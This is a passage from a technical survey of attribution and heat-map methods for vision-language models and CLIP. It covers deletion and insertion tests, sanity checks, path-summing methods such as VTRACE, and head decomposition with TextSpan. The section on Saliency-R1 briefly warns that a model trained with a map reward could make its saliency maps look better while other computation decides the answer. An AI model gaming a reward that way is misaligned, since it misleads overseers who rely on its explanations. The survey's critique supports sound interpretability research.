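Like occlusion, deletion can lower an answer's probability just by making the image look unnatural. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tries to separate this effect from a real loss of evidence by deleting the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images and retraining the model. Because the new model was trained on images with these gaps, a drop in accuracy means the deleted pixels held information that the rest of the image didn't. But the new model may rely on different evidence from the original. The method also requires retraining the model five times for each attribution method and level of deletion, which would rarely be practical for a large VLM.

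Researchers haven't agreed on what should replace the deleted parts of an image. Shen uses a blurred image, *Saliency-R1* (2026) a blank canvas, and *READ* (2026), which explains video models, the average of the clip, so scores from these papers are hard to compare. The choice may matter less for small deletions. When *AnswerMap* deleted an eighth of each image, switching from grey to blur changed no method's result by more than 1.3 percentage points. The choice could still matter when most of the image is deleted.

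If a heat map follows a dog's outline exactly, deleting the highlighted region leaves a dog-shaped grey patch, which can give away the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask can reveal an image's class and strongly distort the evaluation. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) report a consistent result in *Seeing without Looking*. They covered objects in photographs from POPE and asked whether the objects were present. Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" 90% of the time when only the object's own pixels were blacked out, and 74% of the time when the whole bounding box was. The box hides the silhouette, but it also hides some of the surroundings, so the silhouette may explain only part of the difference.

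A fair comparison also has to remove the same amount of input for each method. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a "soft" test for language models fails to do this because it keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. The test keeps twice as many words for a method whose scores average 0.8 as for one whose scores average 0.4, so the first method may do better without ranking the words any better. They raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that the test keeps the same expected share of words for every method. Ordinary deletion avoids the problem by removing a fixed fraction of the image.

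Deletion scores a heat map too low when the evidence is redundant, as in the picture of two identical brown dogs, because the model can still use whichever dog remains. Retraining doesn't help, since the new model can do the same. Insertion works better here because restoring one dog is enough to recover the answer.

### Answers that barely depend on the evidence

No map can do well on a deletion test if the answer hardly depends on the image. Lan and colleagues randomly removed 75% of the visual tokens, and accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B. The models do use the image, though. Without it, the seven models they tested scored between 50% and 57%, which is close to chance. A random quarter of LLaVA's tokens is still 144 tokens spread across the whole picture, which is often enough to tell whether it contains a bus.

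Replacing the object gives stronger evidence of a problem. Lan and colleagues used an image generator to swap the object named in the question for an unrelated one, so the correct answer became "no". The models still answered "yes" 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of the time. The rest of the scene probably suggested the missing object, as a baseball field suggests a glove.

Lan and colleagues found that covering or replacing the object reduced the model's preference for "yes" over "no", measured as $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$, often without changing its answer. A test that counts only changed answers would miss this effect, so it is better to record the probabilities as well.

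Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured sensitivity to the region that each question was about. An object detector located the region, and Zhang blurred it and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after:

$$\mathrm{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $x_\sigma$ the blurred version and $q$ the question. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of the samples scored below 0.05.

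For 200 samples on Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of samples below 0.05 was 41.5% with the region blurred and 6% with the whole image blurred. Most of these answers therefore depended on the image, but not on that region alone. The detector may sometimes have picked the wrong region, especially in charts. In other cases, the rest of the image may have been enough to produce the answer.

Zhang's explanation is that the image encoder's output reflects the change but the language model doesn't use it. On 83 insensitive samples, a simple classifier used the encoder's output to tell blurred from clean images with 72–79% accuracy, while the models' top answer changed on only 2–11% of the samples. The classifier result is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests, because guessing would score 50% and the blur it detects needn't affect the answer. Zhang also chose samples on which Qwen3-VL's output had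 barely changed, which partly explains the low rate of changed answers.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a better comparison, between an image and an edited version that has a different correct answer. Information about the answer was often readable in the middle layers, but the edit had little influence on the output until a sharp transition in the late layers. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the paper traced the sharpest transition to attention in layer 27. This supports the idea that models can contain visual information without using it, but it doesn't show that this explains Zhang's samples.

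*AnswerMap* deleted the whole image to find out which answers needed it. Deleting the top-ranked region changed 57.4% of the answers that needed the image, compared with 22.0% of those that didn't.

### AnswerMap: asking about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips. It shows each strip to the model alone and asks whether the thing in question is present, for example "a truck number 14 on a snow bank". The strip's score is the probability of "yes" when "yes" and "no" are the only options. Each cell of the map is the product of the scores for its row $i$ and column $j$:

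$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

If the truck's row scores 0.9 and its column 0.8, the cell where they cross gets their product, 0.72. Another cell in the same row gets only 0.09 if its column scores 0.1. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion. *AnswerMap* needs only the probabilities of the two answers, so it also works on closed models that provide them, such as GPT-6-sol.

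Multiplying rows by columns can highlight empty cells. If there are matching trucks at the top left and bottom right, the empty cells at the top right and bottom left light up as well. When strips are narrow, the model can no longer recognise what is in them. Agreement with the model's own pointing nearly disappeared with 40 strips in each direction. Combining a 3 × 3 map with a 5 × 5 one is a better use of 16 runs. Their boundaries fall in different places, so together they divide each side into seven parts while keeping the strips wide.

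*AnswerMap* evaluates its maps in two ways. The agreement test prompts the model to point at an object and computes an AUC, the probability that the map ranks the cell containing that point above a random cell, so 0.5 is chance. The deletion test greys out the eight cells the map scores highest, out of 64, and counts how many correct answers change. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B, with agreement measured on RefCOCOg, a set of object descriptions.

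| Method | Agreement (AUC) | TextVQA answers changed | GQA answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 × 8 | 0.82 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Relevancy (Chefer and colleagues) | 0.66 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The combined 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 map reached an agreement of 0.85. Agreement was exactly 0.50 with a blank image and 0.48 with a different photograph, so the wording of the question alone doesn't reveal the location.

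The agreement test is still a weak test of faithfulness because it compares two outputs of the same model. Asking which strips contain the truck is nearly the same as asking the model to point at the truck. If the model mistakes a bus for the truck, both methods will probably indicate the bus. High agreement shows that the strips recover where the model places the object, but it doesn't show which pixels led to the model's answer to a different question.

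The attention score of 0.38 is also weaker evidence against attention maps than it seems. *AnswerMap* scored one map per layer and chose the best of 36 layers, but a single map for a layer doesn't show what its best heads do. It also tried choosing heads separately for each example, which worked no better than chance, but it did not test the published method it adapted, which chooses heads using a set of calibration examples. On Qwen3-VL-8B, attention from the best layer reached 0.63, so the smaller model's result doesn't generalize even to another model in the same family.

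Deletion is stronger evidence because it changes the full image and reruns the original question. It also addresses the worry that an isolated strip is an unusual input and shows only whether the strip is sufficient on its own. The regions that *AnswerMap* found by testing isolated strips were often necessary in the full image too. However, deleting them changed only slightly more answers than deleting the regions found by occlusion, and the difference was less than one percentage point in the three other models tested. *AnswerMap*'s main advantage on this test is that it does about as well as occlusion with a quarter of the runs.

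The maps have some practical value. On POPE, the highest score in the map separated correct from hallucinated "yes" answers with an AUROC of 0.833. Adding a close-up of the top region corrected half of Qwen3-VL-4B's 42 wrong answers on TextVQA, but a random close-up corrected 38% of them. Overall accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.4%.

### Randomising the model

If a heat map stays the same when the model's learned weights are destroyed, it can't be explaining what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used this idea to test explanations of image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

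Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Such a map can look excellent because it traces the object's outlines.

Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had random weights, although the signs of the scores were scrambled. The method multiplies gradients by the input, which can preserve the picture's structure whatever the gradients are. A person looking only at the brightness of the map could easily miss the change in signs.

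A map can pass these checks by changing with the weights and still highlight the wrong evidence. Failing doesn't always prove that a map is unfaithful, because the result also depends on the data. If an image contains only one object, the trained and random networks may produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built tasks with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the modified check.

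*READ* also checks whether the map changes with the class being explained. The equivalent for a VLM would be to compare the maps for "brown" and "white". As a control, *READ* includes a map that always highlights the centre. That map fails both checks because it depends on neither the weights nor the class. It could still do well on deletion if the important objects were usually in the middle, so deletion and randomisation catch different errors.

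### What attribution scores can't guarantee

Some limits are mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

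A feature's score under a complete method does not determine whether increasing that feature slightly would raise the output. Suppose a model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. As the input goes from 0 to 2, one possible function rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases, but a small further increase in the input would raise the first function's output and lower the second's.

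Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any feature and any pair of local behaviours, provided the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. For any rule that decides between the two behaviours from the scores alone,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour correctly. Random guessing already achieves equality, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

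The theorem concerns what the scores guarantee across all the models in a class, so a heat map may still work well on one particular trained model. It doesn't cover plain gradients, which are reliable for sufficiently small changes, or occlusion, whose scores needn't add up to the total. In experiments with trained image classifiers, though, all five methods tested, including plain gradients, performed close to chance. Those experiments scored single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own, so scores for larger regions may be more useful.

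*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions. Standard feature scores can fail with just one group of correlated features, but scores for whole groups can work. This suggests scoring the two dogs in the picture together as well as separately.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether "brown" depends on the colour of the dog's back, one can recolour the back and ask the model again, as the LVLM-Interpret team did with the yellow shirt. A heat map can help choose which region to change, even when its scores can't predict the effect of the change.

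## How is the image's influence traced when the model writes out its reasoning?

The methods above mostly explain a single word, such as "brown". Current models often write a paragraph of reasoning before they answer, which makes attribution harder in two ways.

Many words in a response barely depend on the image. In "The young woman is wearing a floral dress", "woman" and "floral" depend on the photograph, but "the" and "is" hardly do. Averaging the maps for all the words therefore dilutes the maps of the informative words with those of the filler words.

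The image can also influence the answer through words the model has already written. Suppose a model reads the numbers 23 and 22 from a table, writes them down and then subtracts. The subtraction no longer requires the table, so an attribution map for the final "−1" may highlight almost nothing in the image, even though the answer came from the table.

### Deciding which words count

GLIMPSE, Shen's method, extends Chefer and colleagues' relevance maps to whole responses. It makes one map per generated word, which takes one backward pass each, and then averages the maps with the weights

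$$\beta_t = \frac{p_t\, a_t}{\sum_k p_k\, a_k}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to word $t$, and $a_t$ is the average relevance of the prompt's tokens to that word. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B described some dishes of food, it wrongly mentioned noodles, but it gave that word a low probability, so the word had little effect on the combined map. This makes the map cleaner, but tracing the source of the error requires looking at the map for that word alone.

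A model's confidence in a word is also an unreliable sign of whether the word depends on the image, because models are often most confident about words that follow from the text. Relevance to the prompt only partly corrects for this, since it doesn't measure use of the image either.

GLIMPSE still did well on deletion. With up to 30% of the image removed, its normalised score was 0.617 (lower is better), compared with 0.723 for raw attention and 0.719 for Chefer and colleagues' method restricted to the last 12 layers. Much of its quality seems to depend on a setting that favours later layers. Without it, GLIMPSE's agreement with human attention maps fell from 1.014 to −0.210, on a scale where zero means no agreement. Shen chose the strength of this setting that performed best, rather than measuring it inside the model.

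Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, compare each word's sensitivity to the image with its sensitivity to the text. At every layer, they use the logit lens to get a logit for the generated word, then take its gradient with respect to each attention weight. A head $i$ in layer $l$ gets the weight

$$w^{l,i} = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{s \in \text{image}} g_s^{l,i} - \max_{s \in \text{text}} g_s^{l,i}\Big)$$

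where $g_s$ is the gradient for attention to token $s$. A head whose largest gradient is 2.0 on the image and 1.2 on the text gets a weight of 0.8. If the image gradient were only 0.5, the weight would be zero. The word's map is the weighted sum of the heads' gradients on the image. The same comparison, made across all heads and layers at once, decides how much the word counts in the map for the whole response.

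LLaVA's tokenizer splits "suitcase" into "suit" and "case". In a photograph of old luggage, the map for "suit" highlighted the suitcases, while the map for "case" was almost empty, because "case" can be predicted from "suit". The method can also separate two uses of one word. For "A gray cat is sitting next to an orange cat", it highlighted a different cat for each use of "cat". Decoding the fixed visual tokens gives the same initial map for both uses.

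One weakness of DEX-AR is that it uses the gradients without multiplying them by the attention weights. In the earlier example of the wall, the dog's back and the pillow, the dog's back would score about 2.0 even if the head had given it no attention. The map shows where more attention would favour the word, which may differ from where the head's information came from.

Bousselham and colleagues tested the maps by deleting the top-ranked pixels and measuring perplexity, which rises as the correct answer becomes less probable. The score is the area under the perplexity ratio as the deleted share rises from 0 to 90%, so it would be 0.9 if deletion changed nothing. For LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet photographs, DEX-AR scored 2.31, raw attention 2.17 and the Token Activation Map 1.82. On the question set VQAv2, DEX-AR scored 0.93, the same as Chefer and colleagues' method. None of the methods found regions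 that mattered much on VQAv2, and the small differences between them are weak evidence that any one is better. The test also uses the reference answer, which the model may not have given.

One test of word filtering used sentences such as "I see a bus as well as a car", in which the filler words were known. Filtering both heads and words raised the share of attribution on the right targets from 45% to 95%. This is an easy case, since the filler phrases come from a fixed template. In real reasoning, a word like "therefore" or "left" is harder to classify.

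### Showing the model one region at a time

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, avoid gradients altogether. Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into about 64 irregular regions and looks for a set $S$ that is both sufficient and necessary for the chosen words:

$$F(S) = \sum_t p(y_t \mid S) + \sum_t \big(1 - p(y_t \mid V \setminus S)\big)$$

$V$ is the full set of regions, and the model always receives the prompt and the earlier words. The search starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that raises $F$ most. Words that don't depend on the image have little effect on which regions are chosen. For example, if "is" has a probability of 0.95 whichever regions are visible, it adds the same amount to every candidate region's score.

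EAGLE then scores how much each word depends on the image. It tracks the word's probability as the regions appear in ranked order and adds up how far each value lies above the lowest one. If the probabilities for "dog" are 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the score is 0 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.7. A word whose probability stays at 0.95 scores zero. Chen and colleagues prefer this to comparing the full image with no image, because a probability can rise and then fall as more regions appear.

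On captions by LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE's insertion score was 0.597, compared with 0.530 for the better of two rival methods. The gap was wider, at 0.534 to 0.412, when the test counted only words whose scores changed by more than 0.2 with the whole image masked. EAGLE's lead on the visual questions in MMVP also grew, from 0.02 to 0.08. Scoring whole sentences therefore hides much of the difference between good and bad maps. As with Xing and colleagues' optimised masks, some of EAGLE's lead comes from optimising almost the same quantity that the tests measure. EAGLE is also slow, taking 258 seconds per LLaVA caption compared with 36 for those masks, though it needs a third of the memory.

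EAGLE describes a word with a low score as relying on "language priors", which can be misleading in a long response. The model can predict "case" from "suit" without the image, but it wrote "suit" because of the image. The final "−1" in the table example would get a low score for the same reason. Filtering out such words gives a good map of direct reliance on the image but misses indirect reliance.

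### Adding up the indirect paths

VTRACE, the method in *Tracing the Evidence*, tries to recover the indirect influence. It has three stages.

The first stage scores how much each earlier token $i$ contributes directly to each later token $j$. Let $f_i$ be what a head would copy from token $i$, in the form in which it writes to the residual stream. VTRACE subtracts the average $f$ over all input tokens of the same modality, giving $\tilde{f}_i$, and compares the result with the whole attention update $\Delta_j$ at the later position:

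$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\max\big(0,\ \sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{l,h}\,\langle \tilde{f}_i^{\,l,h}, \Delta_j^{l}\rangle\big)}{\lVert \Delta_j^{l} \rVert}$$

Suppose three patches write 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 in the direction of the update. Subtracting their average of 1.2 leaves −0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, so only the third patch gets a positive score. The subtraction removes whatever all image tokens write in common, which can't distinguish one patch from another.

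The second stage adds up every path from an earlier token to a later one. If a patch contributes 0.05 directly to the answer, 0.5 to a word of the reasoning, and that word contributes 1.0 to the answer, the total is 0.05 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.55. For the whole sequence, with $\hat{W}$ the matrix $W$ divided by its largest entry,

$$R = \gamma\hat{W} + \gamma^2\hat{W}^2 + \gamma^3\hat{W}^3 + \cdots = (I - \gamma\hat{W})^{-1} - I$$

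Successive powers of $\hat{W}$ cover paths of one, two, three and more steps. Influence only runs forwards in the text, so no path can be longer than the sequence. This means the series ends, and a single matrix inversion gives its exact sum. The factor $\gamma$ sets the weight given to longer paths, and VTRACE uses 1, which applies no discount.

In one example, the decisive patch, on a police officer's cap, ranked 164th of 176 when scored directly. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths, including those through "wearing" and "badge", raised it to 2nd. More generally, the image got only 0.7% of the credit for an answer from direct contributions, compared with 6.2% from paths of up to eight steps and 8.5% from all paths together.

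The third stage puts image and text on one scale. It replaces the image tokens, the prompt's text tokens, or both with padding and measures how far the response's log-probability falls. Suppose the drops are 2 for the image, 3 for the text and 4 for both. The separate drops add up to 5, so the two sources overlap by 1. Shapley values split the overlap equally:

$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 4 - 3) = 1.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{text}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 + 4 - 2) = 2.5$$

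The image's share is 1.5 / 4 = 37.5%. If the raw scores add up to 1 for the image and 9 for the text, VTRACE multiplies every image score by 5.4, which gives the image 5.4 of the new total of 14.4. This scaling does not change the order of the patches, so it matters only when patches and words are ranked together. In that case, text tokens such as answer letters and punctuation would otherwise rank above the image patches.

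On Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE beat seven other methods on all six visual reasoning benchmarks. The other methods included AttnLRP, attention rollout and FlashTrace, which follows a limited number of steps back through the reasoning. When the test removed or restored only image patches, VTRACE's insertion score was on average 6.8% higher and its deletion score 9.3% lower. When patches and words were ranked together, the differences were 7.1% and 18.0%. The path sum accounted for most of the gain. Image insertion fell from 0.631 to 0.578 without it, but only to 0.625 when the average was not subtracted.

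### What the sum assumes

Multiplying along a path assumes that a word passes on whatever it received. But the word "badge" might take the badge's colour from a patch and pass on only the fact that the sentence is about clothing, and the patch would still get credit for the answer. Rollout likewise makes this assumption and adds up every path through the network.

Unlike rollout, VTRACE doesn't keep the layers in order. Because $W$ averages over layers, a path can combine information that reached "badge" in layer 30 with a reading of "badge" in layer 5, before that information had arrived. VTRACE also scores contributions to the whole attention update, whether or not the update makes the words that the model wrote more likely.

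Negative contributions count as zero, so no path can lower the total. If one word of the reasoning points towards "police officer" and another towards "costume", the total can't show that they conflict. The sum also doesn't account for redundancy, so if the same fact from a patch passes through ten words, the patch gets credit ten times, even if one word would have been enough.

Researchers must also choose how much weight to give long paths. VTRACE worked best with no discount, but when *Tracing the Evidence* added the same sum to a rival method called IFR, that method did best when each extra step halved a path's weight. If the best weight were a property of the model, it would presumably not depend on the method used to measure it.

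These objections don't invalidate the experimental results, because the sum could rank patches well even if it describes the computation poorly. But they make it unwise to read a single path, such as the one from the cap through "badge" to the answer, as a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

### Evidence or fluency?

The tests behind these results keep the written response fixed and measure how probable it remains as parts of the input disappear. The score is the geometric mean of the words' probabilities:

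$$f = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid \text{input}, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Keeping the response fixed makes the comparison between methods fair, but it gives the final answer very little weight. Suppose a response has 100 words, each with a probability of 0.9. If deleting a patch lowers the answer's probability to 0.1 and changes nothing else, the score falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. If deleting a patch instead lowers the probability of ten descriptive words to 0.1 and doesn't affect the answer, the score falls to 0.72. A method can therefore do well by finding the patches that influence the description, even if it misses the one that decided the answer.

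The fixed text also supplies part of the evidence. In the paper's table example, blurring the table makes "23" and "22" less probable when the model first writes them. But both numbers remain in the text, so the model can still subtract them, and "−1" may stay as probable as before. The test would then detect that the model read the numbers from the table but miss their effect on the answer, which is the indirect influence VTRACE is supposed to trace.

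The concern about fluency applies most directly to removing words from the prompt, because a response can become improbable when the question no longer makes sense, whatever evidence the model used. The image-only results avoid this problem and are better evidence for VTRACE, although its advantage there is smaller on deletion.

A stronger test would blur the highlighted region before the model starts writing, let it write a new response, and compare the new final answer with the original. One could test the indirect route by leaving the table alone and changing "23" to "25" in the written reasoning. If the answer changes to match, the model was relying on the written number.

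### Using a map as a training reward

*Saliency-R1* uses saliency maps to train the model. Speed matters for this, so it scores only each visual token's direct contribution to a word's logit, which needs no extra passes. To cover the reasoning, it multiplies the attention weights from image to reasoning by those from reasoning to answer. If a reasoning word's attention weight on a patch is 0.4 and the answer's weight on that word is 0.5, the patch gets 0.2 through that word. The paper calls this a heuristic. It is a rough one because it multiplies weights from the same head and layer, while information that reaches a word in one layer is available to later positions only from the next layer on.

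The reward is the share of the map that falls inside a box people drew around the relevant evidence, and it is added to rewards for a correct answer and the right format. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples eight responses to each question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training on 8,080 questions raised the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's map inside the boxes from 19.3% to 30.1% on test questions. Similar training without the map reward reached 25.3%, so the map reward accounts for less than half of the rise.

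This result is weak evidence that the model became more faithful, because the test measures the same ratio that the training rewarded. The model could learn to make tokens inside the box contribute directly to the answer's logit while other routes, such as the MLPs or the indirect paths that the map leaves out, still determine the answer. The map would then look better but explain the answer less accurately. Human boxes may also leave out the best evidence. In Shen's tennis example, a reward based on where people looked would have discouraged the model from using the court's surface, which was the better evidence.

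Accuracy is a more independent check. Across nine benchmarks, the model scored 1.5 points higher on average than one trained without the map reward, so the reward probably taught it something useful about reading images. The higher score doesn't show whether the model's maps remain trustworthy. To test that, one could blur the boxed regions and check whether the model's answers depend on them more after training than before.

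*Tracing the Evidence* describes a safer way to use attribution in training. The method uses VTRACE to find the 40% of response tokens that matter most and gives them 1.5 times the usual weight in GRPO. This raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average score on eight benchmarks from 64.0 to 65.3. The model isn't rewarded for producing a particular map, so training puts less pressure on it to distort one.

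## How can an image embedding be divided among heads and patches?

CLIP's image encoder adds separate pieces to form its output, so one can divide the output exactly rather than estimate each piece's share. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) first worked out this split for CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. The split gives each attention head and patch a share of CLIP's score for how well an image matches a text.

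### The split

CLIP's vision transformer adds a position called the class token to the image patches. It starts as the same learned vector for every image and gathers information from the patches through attention. At the end, the encoder multiplies the class token's vector by a projection matrix $P$, which maps it into the space that images share with text.

The class token has a residual stream like any other position, so its final vector is its starting vector plus everything the layers added. Because $P$ is linear, it can be applied to each term separately:

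$$M(I) = P z_0^0 + \sum_{l} P m^l + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $M(I)$ is the embedding of image $I$, $z_0^0$ is the class token's starting vector, and $m^l$ is what the MLP in layer $l$ adds to the class token. The term $c_{i,l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ copies from position $i$. It depends on the class token's attention weight $\alpha$, the vector $z$ at that position, and $W_{VO}$, the product of the head's value and output matrices. A large CLIP model with 24 layers of 16 heads each and 256 patches has about 98,000 such terms for the patches.

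Every term is a vector in the shared space, so its dot product with a text's vector measures how much it adds to the match. CLIP divides the total by the lengths of the image and text vectors. Dividing each term's dot product by the same lengths gives shares that add up to the similarity score. The encoder also normalises the class token's vector just before the projection. To account for this, Gandelsman and colleagues include the scale from the actual run in $P$ and split the constant part equally among the terms.

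Suppose there are only two heads and two patches, and the text is "a brown dog":

| | Dog patch | Wall patch | Head's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour head | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Location head | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Patch's total | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Summing a row gives a head's score, and summing a column gives a patch's score. The patch scores form a heat map. Unlike an attention map, it can show that the wall lowers the match with the text. It can still assign evidence to the wrong patch, as other maps can, if the encoder has moved that evidence between patches.

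### Which layers write the embedding?

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the terms by mean-ablation, replacing chosen terms with their averages over ImageNet's validation images and measuring how often CLIP still picked the right class name. Replacing all the MLP terms lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L, the model they studied most closely, and by 1.7 and 3.2 points in two other models. Replacing the attention terms in every layer except the last four also made little difference, but replacing those in the last four layers ruined the model's accuracy.

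These figures measure only direct effects, so the MLPs and early layers may still be essential. If an early MLP detects a dog in a patch and a late head copies the result to the class token, the split attributes the entire contribution to the head.

### Naming the heads with TextSpan

A head's score for one text doesn't reveal what the head does in general. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore wrote TextSpan, an algorithm that looks for descriptions that account for how a head's output varies between images. For each head, it works as follows:

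1. Collect the head's output vectors for many images.
2. Encode a large pool of descriptions with CLIP's text encoder, and keep only the part of each vector that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
3. Take the dot product of every description with every output, and choose the description whose dot products vary most across the images.
4. Remove that description's direction from all the outputs and all the other descriptions.
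5. Repeat until the set is large enough.

Removing the direction keeps the algorithm from choosing near-synonyms. Suppose a head's outputs vary independently along two directions, with a variance of 9 along the first and 4 along the second. The vector for "red" is (1, 0), for "crimson" (0.95, 0.31) and for "striped" (0, 1). Their scores are 9, 8.5 and 4, so the algorithm chooses "red". After it removes that direction, "crimson" scores only 0.4, so it chooses "striped" next.

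Some of the resulting sets had an obvious theme. The table gives examples from ViT-L, whose last layer is number 23.

| Head | Apparent role | Two of its top five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | Location | "Picture taken in Cyprus"; "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch"; "An isosceles triangle" |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color"; "Image with a red color" |
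| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects"; "Image with four people" |

To check that the descriptions captured the heads' output, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each late head's output that lay along its chosen descriptions and averaged out everything else. With 60 descriptions per head, ViT-L's accuracy was 72.8%, close to the original 75.3%. This result is limited evidence because each head's output has only 64 independent directions, and 60 descriptions can cover nearly all of them regardless of their meaning. Stronger evidence is that sentences written by ChatGPT did better than common English words or random vectors at every set size from 10 to 60.

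### Do the names and maps hold up in use?

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP tends to misclassify a waterbird on land because it relies on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions, picked out the heads that seemed to encode location, and replaced their direct contributions with averages. This raised ViT-L's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%.

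Removing ten random heads also helped, reaching 57.7% in the best of five tries, so choosing heads by their descriptions added about 15 points. In the two other models, it added only 5 and 6 points. The random control is needed because some heads hurt performance. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that removing one harmful head from a smaller CLIP model raised its mean recall on a retrieval task by up to 1.2%.

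Misleading words written on a photograph can make CLIP misclassify it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, identified heads that respond to writing and, while the model ran, moved their attention from the patches to the class token. Across five CLIP models, this raised accuracy on such photographs by up to 46.9% and lowered it on ordinary images by at most 1%. Later layers could react to the change, so the result is better causal evidence than subtracting terms from a finished sum.

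Gandelsman and colleagues tested the spatial maps on 4,276 ImageNet images with outlined objects. They computed each patch's score for the class name, subtracted the average map over all class names, and marked everything above a threshold as the object. The overlap with the true outlines (mean intersection over union) was 54.5%, compared with 47.5% for an earlier method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf and 43.8% for raw attention.

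Because the scores are shares of CLIP's actual output, their overlap with the object's outline shows that most of the direct evidence for a class name comes from positions on the object. Without that link to the output, overlap with an outline usually measures only plausibility.

### Where the names fail

Many heads have no clear theme. The top descriptions for head 10 in layer 20 are a bowl, a bottle, "Nostalgic pathways", a laptop and "Reflective ocean view". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or that the head may make sense only in combination with others.

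Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, measured how well each head's descriptions fit together. They had ChatGPT name a theme for the head's top five descriptions, then used three language models to count how many of the five fit that theme. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, disabling the heads whose five descriptions all fit lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 68.2% to 51.7%. Disabling the heads with at most one fitting description lowered it only to 65.4%.

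That pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In a ViT-B-16 trained on the public LAION data, disabling the coherent heads lowered accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 from 82.8% to 78.9%, but disabling the incoherent ones lowered it to 75.4%. A head can evidently matter a good deal even if five phrases don't capture its role.

Even a consistent set of descriptions may cover only a small part of a head's output. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) found that the direction of greatest variation in a late head's output accounts for only about 10% of the variation on average. For a head that responds to letters, that direction alone yielded nearly the same descriptions as TextSpan. For other heads, the role seemed to be spread over several directions.

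The names given to heads also depend on the pool of descriptions. Gandelsman and colleagues started with general descriptions from ChatGPT, then asked for more examples of patterns they had already noticed, such as colours and letters. The added examples described those heads better, but also made colour and letter heads easier to find than heads for properties nobody had thought of.

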